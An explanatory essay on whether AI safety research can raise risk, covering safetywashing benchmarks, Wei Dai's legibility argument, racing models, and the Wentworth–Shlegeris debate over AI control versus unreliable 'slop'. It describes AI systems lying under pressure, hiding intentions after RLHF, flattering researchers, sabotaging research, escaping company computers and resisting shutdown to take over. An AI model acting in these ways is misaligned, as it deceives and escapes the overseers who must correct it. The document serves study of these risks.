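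Christiano rejects the idea that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment, and says researchers should be able to explain how their work addresses an important failure. He favours, for example, training models to answer correctly where people can't easily check, and investigating cases where a model seems to have information that its answers leave out. He expects such work to keep making AI more useful, so people who object to any acceleration would still object to it.

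One way to look for disguised product research is to check whether a safety test measures anything besides general ability. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Safetywashing*, a term they use for presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. They took dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and used principal component analysis to find the single scale that best summarised them. That scale accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this scale and their ranking on each of various safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

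Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. The correlation was about the same for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A model could therefore score higher on either test just by being more capable, without any separate progress on safety. The correlation was strongly negative for tests of dangerous knowledge, because more capable models knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

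The choice of measure could greatly change the result. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Its correlation with general ability was above 0.9 using the Brier score, a common measure, but about 0.2 using a measure that captures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score also improves when a model is right more often, so it partly measures ability.

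These correlations show that some tests are poor evidence of distinct progress on safety, but not that safety research caused the gains in ability. Establishing that would require comparing models trained with and without a particular technique. Even when the correlation is high, Ben, who mainly fears slop, has reason to welcome a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whether or not it improved only by becoming more capable. Anna has much less reason to, because an AI can know the truth and still lie.

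In a 2025 test called MASK, Ren and other colleagues measured accuracy and honesty separately. They first asked models neutral questions to find out what the models believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them.

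## The case that fixing visible problems raises the danger from hidden ones

The acceleration objection applies to research that makes AI more useful, but another objection applies even to research that only removes a fault. If a company has held back a system because of that fault, fixing it lets the company release the system with any other faults that nobody has noticed.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai turned this worry into a general argument about which problems researchers should choose. Dai is a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, and has written about AI risk for many years. He calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and government officials can easily recognise or understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot. He treats these as two separate kinds for simplicity, but agrees that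 legibility is a matter of degree.

### Wei Dai's argument

The argument starts from the claim that the people in charge are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while they can see an unsolved problem with it (a legible problem), but may well do so if the only problems left are ones they can't see (illegible problems). Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason for delay, so powerful AI arrives sooner and researchers have less time to solve the illegible ones. Wei Dai concludes that, for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has little value and may do harm, much as work on AI capabilities does.

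His examples of legible problems include chatbots that say they want humanity to go extinct or that help terrorists build biological weapons. At first he gave no examples of illegible ones, because he expected most readers to misunderstand them or deny that they were real. After many requests, he published a list of problems that he had tried to make more legible over the years. Many are philosophical, such as whether AI systems will be any good at philosophy.

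If leaders recognised an illegible problem, they would have a reason to wait until someone solved it. Wei Dai therefore considers making a problem legible "almost as good as solving it". He also thinks making a problem legible is usually a better use of time than trying to solve it while it is still obscure. Such problems are hard, and even a correct solution might never reach a deployed system if leaders saw no need for it.

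Once a problem becomes legible, work on solving it can turn from good to harmful. The problem is now delaying deployment, and solving it could let deployment go ahead while other problems may still be illegible. Wei Dai wants researchers and organisations to notice when this happens and change direction. One commenter found this puzzling, since a problem that everyone can see is in "grave risk of being solved". But Wei Dai wants leaders to recognise as many of the dangerous problems as possible before researchers solve the ones that are already holding up deployment.

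### When a fix raises the total risk

The argument depends on what a company would do if the visible problems weren't fixed. Suppose a new system's visible problems carry a 30% risk of catastrophe and its hidden ones carry 20%. With a fix that cut the visible risk to 5%, the company would deploy the system. Without the fix, its leaders might wait until researchers had made progress on both kinds of problem, or they might deploy anyway.

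| What happens | Legible risk | Illegible risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders deploy without the fix | 30% | 20% | 44% |
| Researchers find the fix and leaders deploy | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Leaders wait for progress on both | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |

The totals treat the two risks as independent, so the total risk with the fix is 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24%. The fix raises the risk by 9.5 percentage points if leaders would otherwise have waited, and lowers it by 20 points if they would have deployed anyway. On average, it therefore raises the risk only if the chance that leaders would have waited is above about 68%.

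That figure depends on how much waiting would reduce the illegible risk. If that risk would fall only from 20% to 18%, waiting would bring the total down to 22.1%, and the fix would do harm only if leaders were at least 91% likely to wait. If nobody made any progress on the illegible problems, the fix could do no harm. Wei Dai says that researchers and funders tend to neglect these problems because they can't see them either, so a delay alone might not reduce the risk much. This supports his case for making problems legible, but it also weakens the case against solving problems that are already legible.

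The same example shows why he values legibility so highly. Suppose leaders deploy whenever the risk they can see is below 10%. After the fix they see a risk of 5% and deploy, although the true risk is 24%. If someone had first made the other problems legible, leaders would have seen the full 24% and waited until the risk from those problems fell to about 5%.

### When developers accept too much risk

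Even a developer who could see every problem might deploy too early. An earlier post, *When is AI safety research harmful*, argues that a developer deploys once the risk falls below a level it finds acceptable. That level may be far too high for everyone else, because the developer would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Most of the harm might fall on future generations who would never be born, or on people trapped in a totalitarian state that relies on AI.

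Suppose a developer gains G from a successful deployment and loses L in a catastrophe. If p is the probability of catastrophe, deploying is worthwhile for the developer when

(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G / (G + L)

In a hypothetical example, a developer who would lose ten times as much from a catastrophe as they would gain from success will deploy at any risk below about 9%. If humanity's loss would be a thousand times the gain, nobody should deploy until the risk is below about 0.1%. Research that cuts the risk from 15% to 8% then does harm, because a developer who was holding back will now deploy at 80 times the acceptable risk. A further cut to 4% does good, because the developer would have deployed at 8% anyway.

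The post also argues that the value of extra research depends on how difficult safety is and whether it comes all at once or by degrees. If a system is either safe or not, extra research matters most when the field has already done a moderate amount. With much less, the system will probably be unsafe regardless, and with much more it will probably be safe already. The worst case is that safety is very hard and leaders don't realise it, because research then hardly improves the odds of success but still encourages deployment. If safety improves by degrees, all research reduces the harm somewhat. The post ends by favouring continued research, partly because stopping a research programme is easier than starting one.

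Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds an economic model of a similar conflict of interest. Three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each gains from being early but takes account of only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. In the basic scenario, the companies spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. The companies respond by raising the half to 61%, so the risk falls to 66% rather than the 63% it would have reached if they had kept to the same speed. With larger improvements in safety research, the companies' extra speed also cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

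So in this model, better safety research makes companies less careful but still reduces the risk. When a common rule sets one speed for all three companies, they also move faster, and the risk still falls, from 5.8% to 4.9%. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates, but the comparison is useful because Gan's companies, unlike Wei Dai's leaders, know the full danger and can adjust their speed a little at a time. The arguments that safety research does net harm assume either that leaders can't see some of the danger or that a small improvement can lead them to release a system they would otherwise hold back.

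*Alignment Backfire* (2026) compares alignment with road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman linked seat-belt laws to more aggressive driving, which cancelled part of the protection the belts gave. The paper proposes that alignment methods move risk to places where people rarely measure it. The seat-belt evidence doesn't establish that, and the analogy suggests a partial loss of the benefit, as in Gan's model.

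### Whether leaders would wait

Several commenters on Wei Dai's post doubted that leaders would hold back a system because of visible problems. One called the expectation that they would "the halt assumption" and pointed out that alignment was plainly unsolved but nobody was halting. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter thought competition would push leaders to deploy a system even if someone showed them that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

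Wei Dai replied that his argument still holds for any problem that really would delay deployment, whether or not it is the most obvious one. This defends the argument but limits it to fewer problems. He had the idea while wondering why he felt bad that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, was joining Anthropic. One commenter thought Carlsmith would work on the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave, and that the company was extremely unlikely to slow down because the document was poor. The commenter argued that without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and Anthropic would have a worse document. If so, Wei Dai's argument doesn't apply to Carlsmith's work, even though the problem is legible.

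Preventing models from helping with biological weapons fits the argument better, since Wei Dai names it as something that can hold up a release. One reader reported caring slightly less about such threats after reading the post. But a legible problem can also be extremely dangerous. Carla, who fears misuse most in the first section's example, would think that fixing this problem removes most of the risk and that the illegible problems add little. She could accept everything Wei Dai says about how leaders behave and still want researchers to work on the fix.

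Whether one company waits also depends on its rivals. If three companies could each deploy a similar system and decided independently, each would have to be about 88% likely to wait to give a 68% chance that all three waited. In practice, their decisions would affect one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

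The two economists model a pair of companies in this position. If the danger is small compared with the profits from further development, each company continues whatever the other does. If the danger is large enough, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too. Even then, if each would be too slow to find out that the other had stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes, because a company that stopped would fall behind before its rival followed.

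*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which two companies can also slow down and later resume. AI is safe up to a certain level of capability, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Beyond that level, a disaster could end both companies' profits. The companies always race if the danger beyond the safe level is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either if it is intermediate. Holding back is easier to sustain when the safe level rises faster.

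So safety research could push companies in either direction. It encourages racing if it makes exceeding the safe level less dangerous, and patience if it raises the safe level faster. The companies in the model know how great the danger is. If real companies respond only to the danger they can see, fixing a legible problem could make them race when they would have held back had they known the true danger, which is close to Wei Dai's fear. The model can't show how often that happens, and it counts only the companies' own profits, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

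Some experimental evidence also suggests that competition affects caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants in a simplified race choose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. People playing a game have much less at stake than company executives, but the result suggests that a leader's willingness to wait may depend as much on the company's position as on any belief about the danger. Real companies' responses to the incidents of 2026, when some paused parts of their work, are better evidence.

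Governments could also delay deployment, and safety research may reassure them too. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely about AI risk, expects research to influence policy by showing how tractable alignment looks. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes him on this and includes a false sense of security among eight ways safety work could backfire. Its author still thinks it about 60% likely that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, but has little confidence in that figure.

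### Whether illegible problems stay illegible

Another reply to Wei Dai is that researchers often make a problem legible by trying to solve it. One commenter argued that if people come to recognise a problem gradually, work on a half-recognised problem will probably help others see it. A failed solution can have the same effect. Another reader observed that if every defence against *jailbreaks* (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) keeps failing, that supports a more cautious policy. Work on a legible problem would then slow deployment, at least until someone found a working defence.

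Wei Dai attributes a related defence to Paul Christiano, which is that aligning today's models may teach researchers what they need to know to align much more capable ones, a less legible problem. Wei Dai would ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Like Christiano, the commenter who defended Carlsmith's move to Anthropic expected the most valuable safety work to happen just before AI became dangerous. Researchers could then demonstrate the problems in experiments, which would make them more legible but also much easier to solve. Wei Dai compares legible and illegible problems assuming they are equally tractable, but the commenter argues that legible ones are usually easier to solve.

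People also disagree about which problems leaders can see. One commenter thought Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had used similar reasoning in a 2023 talk. In the commenter's reading, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies are not yet working on but will recognise by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI, so that researchers can have a solution ready when the companies want one. Many researchers who work on today's models may believe they are already doing this, because they think executives and officials don't understand the problems they study. Wei Dai thinks leaders already understand most of those problems, and doubts they will understand the philosophical ones in time. If that is the real disagreement, both sides could accept Dai's argument and still choose different work.

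Even people who study AI risk don't all see the same problems. Commenters noted that gradual disempowerment seems an obvious problem to some, while others think it would hardly matter once alignment was solved. Wei Dai criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, for concentrating on takeover by a misaligned AI. He argues that if someone found a convincing solution to misalignment, the public would see no further reason to wait, even though many other problems would remain.

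Some critics suspect that illegible problems are neglected because they matter less. One commenter thought that most of the philosophical questions could wait until people had built a highly capable, corrigible AI, though someone would then have to decide how to correct it. The commenter also worried that the post would draw scarce talent away from urgent problems. Wei Dai's argument makes this hard to settle, because if nobody can clearly explain how a problem leads to catastrophe, the problem could be illegible or it could simply not be dangerous. To justify a delay, someone would have to explain at least one such problem well enough for a sceptic to see the danger.

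### When the fix makes the hidden problem worse

One commenter, apparently John Wentworth, agreed with much of the post but thought the methods used to make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse. This worried him more than the false confidence such progress might give people. His main example was RLHF. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made models more convincing but no more accurate. Training a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning could similarly teach it to hide its intentions instead of giving them up.

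He was also suspicious of any argument that people should avoid a plainly good change because others will react badly to it. Wei Dai answered that the usual case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought the cases differed because capabilities research directly builds something dangerous.

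His version of the objection is easier to test than Wei Dai's, which depends on what leaders would have done without a fix. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can compare models trained with and without a method to see whether it makes them better at concealing their faults. If it does, the method could do harm even if leaders would have deployed the system anyway.

### Small accidents as warnings

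Fixing faults may also prevent small accidents that would have warned people of a larger one. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that companies about to deploy a very powerful AI will probably have seen few major accidents, so they may underestimate the danger to themselves. For example, a household robot that occasionally killed babies would not sell. If safety research prevents such failures in weak systems but not in strong ones, companies will sell the weak systems, make money, and expect the next system to be safe too.

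Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a related argument that doesn't depend on anyone learning from accidents. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb to a height from which the fall could kill her, so giving it to her would be wrong. If an AI system is also certain to fail eventually, and a failure is worse the more powerful the system is, then safety measures that postpone the first failure make it worse. Cappelen and his coauthors present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but its conclusion is hard to believe, and they ask readers to say which premise is false.

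The most obvious premise to reject is that failure is certain. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, a failure will eventually happen, and better safety only postpones it. But if the chance is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the probability that no failure ever happens is about 81%. Anyone who rejects the premise must therefore believe that safety can keep improving quickly, even as AI becomes more powerful.

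Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can prevent failure altogether. These measures rely on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect reliability is much harder to achieve than destruction. Using AI to improve safety may not help enough, because the same abilities can also do harm, and even a short period in which the harmful uses are ahead could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't make failure certain. Even a modest chance of avoiding failure altogether could outweigh the harm from making any failure that does happen worse.

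The argument also covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that people may learn more from a serious accident than from a trivial one, as a climber may change her methods after breaking an ankle but not after a bruise. If so, safety measures could make later failures less likely by postponing the first one and making it worse. But this works only if the accident is bad enough to change people's behaviour and not so bad that they can't recover. Cappelen and colleagues define an AI failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, so even the early failure they compare with a low fall would be a disaster.

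How much warning small accidents would give depends on the threat model. Someone who fears slop can expect weak systems to make many visible mistakes of the kind that would later be catastrophic, and might worry that fixing each one will make people trust AI too much. A capable scheming AI would try to avoid any accident that might expose it, so someone who fears scheming can expect fewer useful warnings.

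## The dispute over whether deception or unreliable work is the greater danger

Many alignment researchers hope that early transformative AI could do much of the research on how to align a superintelligence. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) sets the target at an AI that does this work at least as well as the best human experts. People could then make the same progress as they would with human labour alone, but much faster. The plan could fail if the AI is scheming and sabotages the research, or if it means no harm but produces slop that people mistake for good work.

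Buck Shlegeris and John Wentworth both accept that AIs could deceive people or produce unreliable work. In an exchange that began in January 2025, they disagreed about how much of the field's effort should go towards preventing sabotage by deceptive AIs.

### The case for guarding against scheming

Shlegeris works on *AI control*, the study of safety measures that would prevent unacceptable harm even if a company's AI were misaligned and tried to defeat them. He and his colleagues at Redwood Research believe companies could protect themselves this way against early transformative AI without a fundamental breakthrough. They don't expect such measures to be enough for a vastly superhuman AI.

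Shlegeris argues that scheming is the main plausible way for the first extremely useful AIs to cause a catastrophe. A scheming AI might escape from the company's computers or sabotage its research on a large scale. He considers it common sense that preventing this reduces risk, and thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who would ignore scheming. One commenter added that someone could use an escaped AI to engineer a pandemic, and that an AI could secretly run its own research inside the company and make itself far more capable.

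Shlegeris called Wentworth's criticism a reasonable account of the limits of control, but found it "very unconvincing" as a reason to give control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He has not published a detailed estimate to support that share. He says one would require forecasting how the development of powerful AI will go, including whether escaped AIs might force developers to build superintelligences they would otherwise have held off building. In that case, early scheming would lead to catastrophe even if the early AIs never killed anyone.

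### The case that slop is the greater danger

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth considers estimates of 2% to 20% sensible for the chance that an early AI schemes successfully, but he thinks this is a small part of the total risk. He thinks a superintelligence would very probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone solves some hard technical problems before it is built. He therefore sees the main danger from early AI as its failing to solve those problems while persuading people that it has. As he describes it, control research deals only with deliberate deception in early systems, so it leaves most of the risk unchanged.

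Wentworth lists several variations on his slop scenario that require no deception. The AI may flatter the alignment team by finding clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. If the team asks the AI to attack its own proposal, it may produce reassuring arguments with subtle holes, because arguments that convince the team are easier to find than a real solution. A large organisation may take a sound solution and implement a simplified version that doesn't work. Someone may test the AI, correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, and forget that an honest AI can still be wrong.

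One commenter objected that several items on the list are failures of leadership that no technical research can prevent, such as executives who want safety work only for show. Wentworth answered that research helps by making a subject well understood, as in electrical engineering, where executives, regulators and mediocre researchers can all rely on established knowledge. The commenter also pointed out that most of the list would threaten any kind of safety research, not only control. Wentworth agreed that several other fields have the same problem to some extent, so his argument singles out control less than his title suggests.

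A harder question for Wentworth is why an AI too unreliable to align a superintelligence would be reliable enough to help build one. A critic raised this about Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, which builds on Wentworth's scenario, asking why the AI's ideas for improving itself wouldn't be slop too. Demski answered that a company can quickly test whether an idea makes its AI better in the short term, and discard it if it doesn't, but can't quickly test what the idea will lead to several generations later. Wentworth similarly expects AI to make breakthroughs in fields where people can check the results, but to produce slop about alignment. He notes that AI already does its most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions, where checking is easiest. Where checking is hard, he expects training to reward answers that only look good, as he sees happening in RLHF.

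Another commenter thought that an AI able to do good alignment research would at least know when it was writing slop, and could try to avoid it. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that a language model trained to predict text might write excellent research after one prompt and poor research after another, because it imitates the kind of author each prompt suggests. While it imitates a poor researcher, it has no particular reason to consider what a better one would have written. Training would have to give the AI a reason to avoid slop, and he sees nothing in current training that does.

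Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has since come to share much of this concern. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he predicts "Slopolis", a situation in which even very capable AIs do poor work and make it look good. He thinks this is the more likely problem around the time AI fully automates AI research. He is more hopeful than Wentworth that some company employees will notice the problem and that remedies will help. His prediction depends partly on AI systems continuing to do much of their reasoning in words that people can read, as today's models do. If developers switch to models whose reasoning nobody can read, he will worry much more about scheming. He expects to worry about it at much higher levels of capability in any case.

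### How much early AI would have to achieve

Some defenders of control think Wentworth sets early AI too difficult a task. In their plan, early AI only has to help build successors that people can trust and that are good enough to replace human safety researchers. Those successors would then work on aligning a superintelligence. One commenter described the aim as building successors at least as trustworthy as humans, and thought scheming was perhaps the main reason this might be very hard.

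A critic replied that few people think human researchers are on course to align a superintelligence within ten years, so if one arrives by then, the necessary ideas will probably have to come from AI. Control would then have to make it safe to rely on AI for new research agendas, which are much harder to check than help with an existing project. The critic later agreed that aiming for trustworthy, slightly superhuman AI made the plan much better, but remained nervous about deciding when to stop monitoring such an AI.

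Wentworth thinks the same weakness would remain if several generations of AI came between the first transformative system and superintelligence. Besides not killing people, each generation has to make sure that the next one actually contributes to solving the problem. A single undetected mistake anywhere in the chain could ruin the result.

He also doubts that methods for supervising early AI will work on later systems. He imagines an AI whose written reasoning is as long and varied as the records of a whole society, so that nobody could read more than a tiny part of it. Some of it would probably discuss deception even if the whole system were harmless. People might also learn little about the system's effects from reading it, just as a charity can talk constantly about reducing poverty without reducing it. Shlegeris thinks control would still lower the risk from "moderately superintelligent"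 models, a term he admits is vague.

Others worry that control could do harm. If it lets companies get useful research out of AI they can't trust, they may use that research to reach superintelligence sooner. Shlegeris says this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, which doesn't make it wrong. A defender of control replied that preventing sabotage speeds up capabilities research only if scheming AIs would have sabotaged that research too. They might prefer to sabotage safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure and sabotage there would be easier to notice. But an early AI might want alignment solved, since a later superintelligence could destroy it along with humanity.

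Two other objections to AI control don't depend on whether scheming is more likely than slop. One critic thought it might be morally horrific to build a surveillance system that forces unwilling AIs to work, and would accept this only if it were likely to save the world. Another commenter worried that control could prevent the small disasters that might warn people about larger ones.

### A two-phase model

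A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* put numbers on Wentworth's argument and came to a different conclusion. In the commenter's model, humanity faces a 10% risk from early transformative AI and then a 99% risk from superintelligence, so the chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.90%. The commenter assumed that control reduces only the early risk and alignment research only the later one, and that an extra billion dollars for either adds 1 to the log-odds of surviving the corresponding phase.

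The odds of surviving are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. With natural logarithms, adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. If the probability of surviving a phase was s, the money therefore multiplies that probability by

e / (1 + (e − 1) × s)

For the early phase, where s is 0.90, the multiplier is only 1.07 because there is little room for improvement. Spending the billion on control raises the chance of surviving both phases from 0.90% to about 0.96%. For superintelligence, where s is 0.01, the multiplier is 2.67, so spending the billion on alignment raises that chance to about 2.4%. The commenter used rounder numbers that amount to doubling the odds, and got 0.95% and 1.8%.

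With these assumptions, alignment research does about 25 times as much good as control, which seems to support Wentworth. The commenter nevertheless concluded that both deserve billions of dollars, because even the smaller gain is worth the money. That holds if the money for control would otherwise go to something unrelated to survival, but not if safety researchers are dividing a fixed budget. The multiplier is always larger for the more dangerous phase, so they should fund only alignment until the two phases are equally dangerous. With the commenter's figures, the first $6.8 billion would all go to alignment. By then the chance of surviving both phases would be 81%, which suggests that the assumed price of safety is far too low.

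Other starting beliefs can reverse the ranking.

| Early risk | Risk from superintelligence | Survival with no extra money | With $1 billion for control | With $1 billion for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.90% | 0.96% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% | 48% | 66% |
| 40% | 20% | 48% | 64% | 55% |

Someone who holds the beliefs in the last row should prioritize control research. They expect the most dangerous period to come early, perhaps because they think AIs that get through it will be trustworthy enough to handle the rest.

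The ranking also depends on how much the money can achieve. With the commenter's original risk estimates, control and alignment would do equally well if a billion dollars for alignment added only about 0.07 to the log-odds instead of 1. Wentworth writes that humanity has no idea how to solve the technical problems of superintelligence. If he is right, the billion dollars might add even less than 0.07, and his pessimism would be a reason to fund control.

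Greenblatt guesses that about a third of the risk comes from AIs that scheme before AI has made human researchers obsolete, and two thirds from later systems. But he thinks the safety community should currently put perhaps 1.5 times as much effort into the early schemers as into making the handover to AI go well, because he finds the handover much harder to work on usefully. Another researcher doubted this, arguing that there are many things to try for the handover and relatively few for scheming.

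The model's most questionable assumption is that control has no effect on the later phase. If a scheming AI would sabotage research on aligning superintelligence, stopping it improves humanity's chances later too. Suppose control also adds 0.1 to the log-odds of surviving superintelligence. The overall chance of survival is then 1.06% instead of 0.96%, so the indirect benefit is larger than the direct one. A 1.06% chance is still well below the 2.4% from funding alignment directly, but someone can agree with Wentworth that early AI probably won't kill anyone and still value control mainly for protecting alignment research.

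### Making AI more coherent and accurate

People who fear slop and people who fear scheming can also disagree about whether an improvement in AI is good. They could disagree, for example, about Demski's proposal to make AI reason more soundly. He argues that if the slop most likely to kill everyone will come from the large AI companies, safety researchers should share much of what they learn about reducing slop so that those companies can use it.

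The critic who had asked about self-improvement thinks this treats reducing slop and increasing power as separate things when they are nearly the same, because an AI that produces slop is simply one that doesn't work very well. On this view, Demski's advice amounts to building extremely capable AI as soon as possible and hoping that it solves alignment. The critic added that people don't need an AI to give them false confidence, since Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses fears of takeover, already believes he knows how to make AI safe.

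Demski thinks current training makes AI convincing faster than it makes AI truthful. He watched a software developer try a tool meant to build whole applications from a short description. The developer called it magic after a few simple examples, but over the next few hours grew less excited and decided it mainly worked well on the things people try first. Demski expects that users will take months or years to become disappointed with later systems, and by then they may have relied on them for something irreversible.

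Some evidence suggests that AI can become more powerful without becoming more reliable. OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to reason through difficult problems, but Jha and colleagues point out that they invented facts about people more often than the company's earlier GPT-4.5. In Greenblatt's experience, the work of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models improved faster in appearance than in quality, especially when it was hard to check. These observations count against the claim that AI produces slop only because it is too weak. But they don't show that researchers could make AI more reliable without also making it more dangerous, and Demski's critic doubts that they could.

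A commenter defending Demski suggested that such research might bring abilities useful for safety forward by three days for every day it brought dangerous ones forward. Researchers would then have three fewer days of working without the AI's help and two more days of working with it before the danger arrived, a net gain if a day with help were worth more than one and a half days without it. The critic thought the ratio was one to one, because a dangerous superintelligence mainly needs the ability to understand complicated subjects correctly, and the same ability would cure slop. The critic advised researchers to do something else until the companies developed this ability themselves, as they would have to on the way to superintelligence.

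Demski doesn't think counting days captures his argument. He pictures AI's abilities as a plateau with cliffs at its edges. A sloppy AI does very well on everything people can easily test, then fails abruptly on slightly different problems, and the people and the AI may both fail to see the edge coming. He compares humanity to a reckless teenager who will sooner or later run off a cliff, and imagines magic shoes that increase running speed but also improve eyesight, reactions and judgement. Demski would give the teenager the shoes if they made reaching adulthood more likely. If the teenager had no chance of surviving either way, he would withhold them, because a slower runner would at least live longer.

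The analogy explains why people who are nearly certain of disaster may oppose research that Demski favours, even if they agree with him about its effects. It doesn't settle whether researchers should publish that research. One commenter agreed that reducing slop would be very useful but would not publish Demski's technical ideas, because the abilities involved seemed too central to AI capabilities in general. The commenter expected companies to use the published ideas mostly to build more powerful systems. Demski's reply depends on his view that the companies are racing anyway, so it is better for them to race with AI that makes fewer mistakes.

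Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, proposes a narrower version of this work, in which safety researchers concentrate on confusing, conceptual questions that even experts struggle to judge. Companies already have commercial reasons to fix careless programming, but he doubts those reasons will lead them to fix the harder cases. He agrees that fixing sloppiness also speeds up capabilities research, and he would rather AI companies were less commercially successful. But he thinks leaving the problem unsolved would very likely be catastrophic, because people will soon have to hand safety research over to AI.

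The same conflict arises over work to stop models from inventing facts, or *hallucinating*, which is the leading example that Jha and colleagues give. People who worry that chatbots spread misinformation would welcome this work. But those who fear an AI takeover may object, because a model with more accurate beliefs could better understand its own situation, including when people are testing it, and this would help it scheme or hide dangerous abilities. They might accept the improvement only if it came with specific measures against scheming.

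Someone who fears takeover could also reject this objection. Greenblatt argues that the danger of scheming depends mostly on a model's underlying ability, not on how well developers have trained it to do useful work. A careful model and a sloppy one with the same underlying ability pose a similar risk, but the careful one gives safety researchers more help. A company could then get the help it needed from a weaker, safer model, but this lowers the risk only if the company stops there. A company that always uses the most powerful system it can build would get more useful work from it but wouldn't reduce the risk of scheming.

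### The crux that Wentworth and Shlegeris identified

Shlegeris told Wentworth that slop would probably be much harder to deal with if the AIs producing it were also scheming. He asked whether Wentworth simply thought they were unlikely to be scheming at that point. Wentworth said that was basically his view, or at least that they were unlikely to scheme enough, or well enough, for scheming to be the main problem. He said that if both problems stayed at roughly their current levels, slop would be by far the greater obstacle to using AI for alignment research.

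Shlegeris thought this implied that it wouldn't matter if huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann were plotting against people, which seemed crazy to him. Wentworth answered that he expected one of several other things to happen. The decisive AIs might arrive before there were huge numbers of von Neumann-level ones. Reading an AI's written reasoning might still be enough to catch it scheming. The AIs might not scheme by default, or might fail because they didn't cooperate with one another. The future might also be too strange for this picture to be useful. He thought these possibilities were together far more likely than the standard story about scheming. Tests of how AI systems fail when they do research can provide evidence about some of these guesses, but Wentworth and Shlegeris were mostly arguing about systems that didn't exist yet.

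About eight months after the exchange began, Wentworth wrote that some readers wrongly believed he owed Shlegeris an answer. He thought neither of them had argued strongly against the other's main point. Shlegeris had said his "central crux" was that preventing early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research seems robustly good. Wentworth said he expected scheming in early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, whereas Shlegeris expected the opposite. They had identified this disagreement but never debated it, which Wentworth thought was fine because not every debate is worth having.

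## The case that aligned AI brings dangers of its own

Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree about the ways early AI is likely to fail, but both want AI that people can trust with important work. Other researchers worry about what people will use such AI for. If a system powerful enough to take over the world obeyed a small group, that group could use it to take over.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this worry as half of a possible dilemma, in which a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) may seize power for itself and an aligned one may help somebody else seize it. They use "AGI" to mean future AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work, and they call an AGI aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

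### The two halves of the dilemma

The argument that misaligned AGI would be dangerous starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some steps would help with almost any final goal. An AGI whose goal was to prove theorems and one whose goal was to make paperclips would both benefit from more computers. Both would also have a reason to stop people from switching them off and, if they could, to overpower humanity.

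Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections to the argument that a misaligned AGI could take over. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power is not generally more useful to an AGI than a moderate amount, and that seizing it has drawbacks. They answer that these would be small for a sufficiently superior AGI, and that more power would keep helping with an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure, though not with a limited one such as having fun tonight. Others suggest that training may give an AGI a set of habits suited to particular situations instead of a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that such an AGI could probably still plan, and that training may reward habits of gaining power. They claim only that the argument for takeover is credible, and accept that an AGI with limited goals, or one that acts on habit, might be misaligned without being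 so dangerous.

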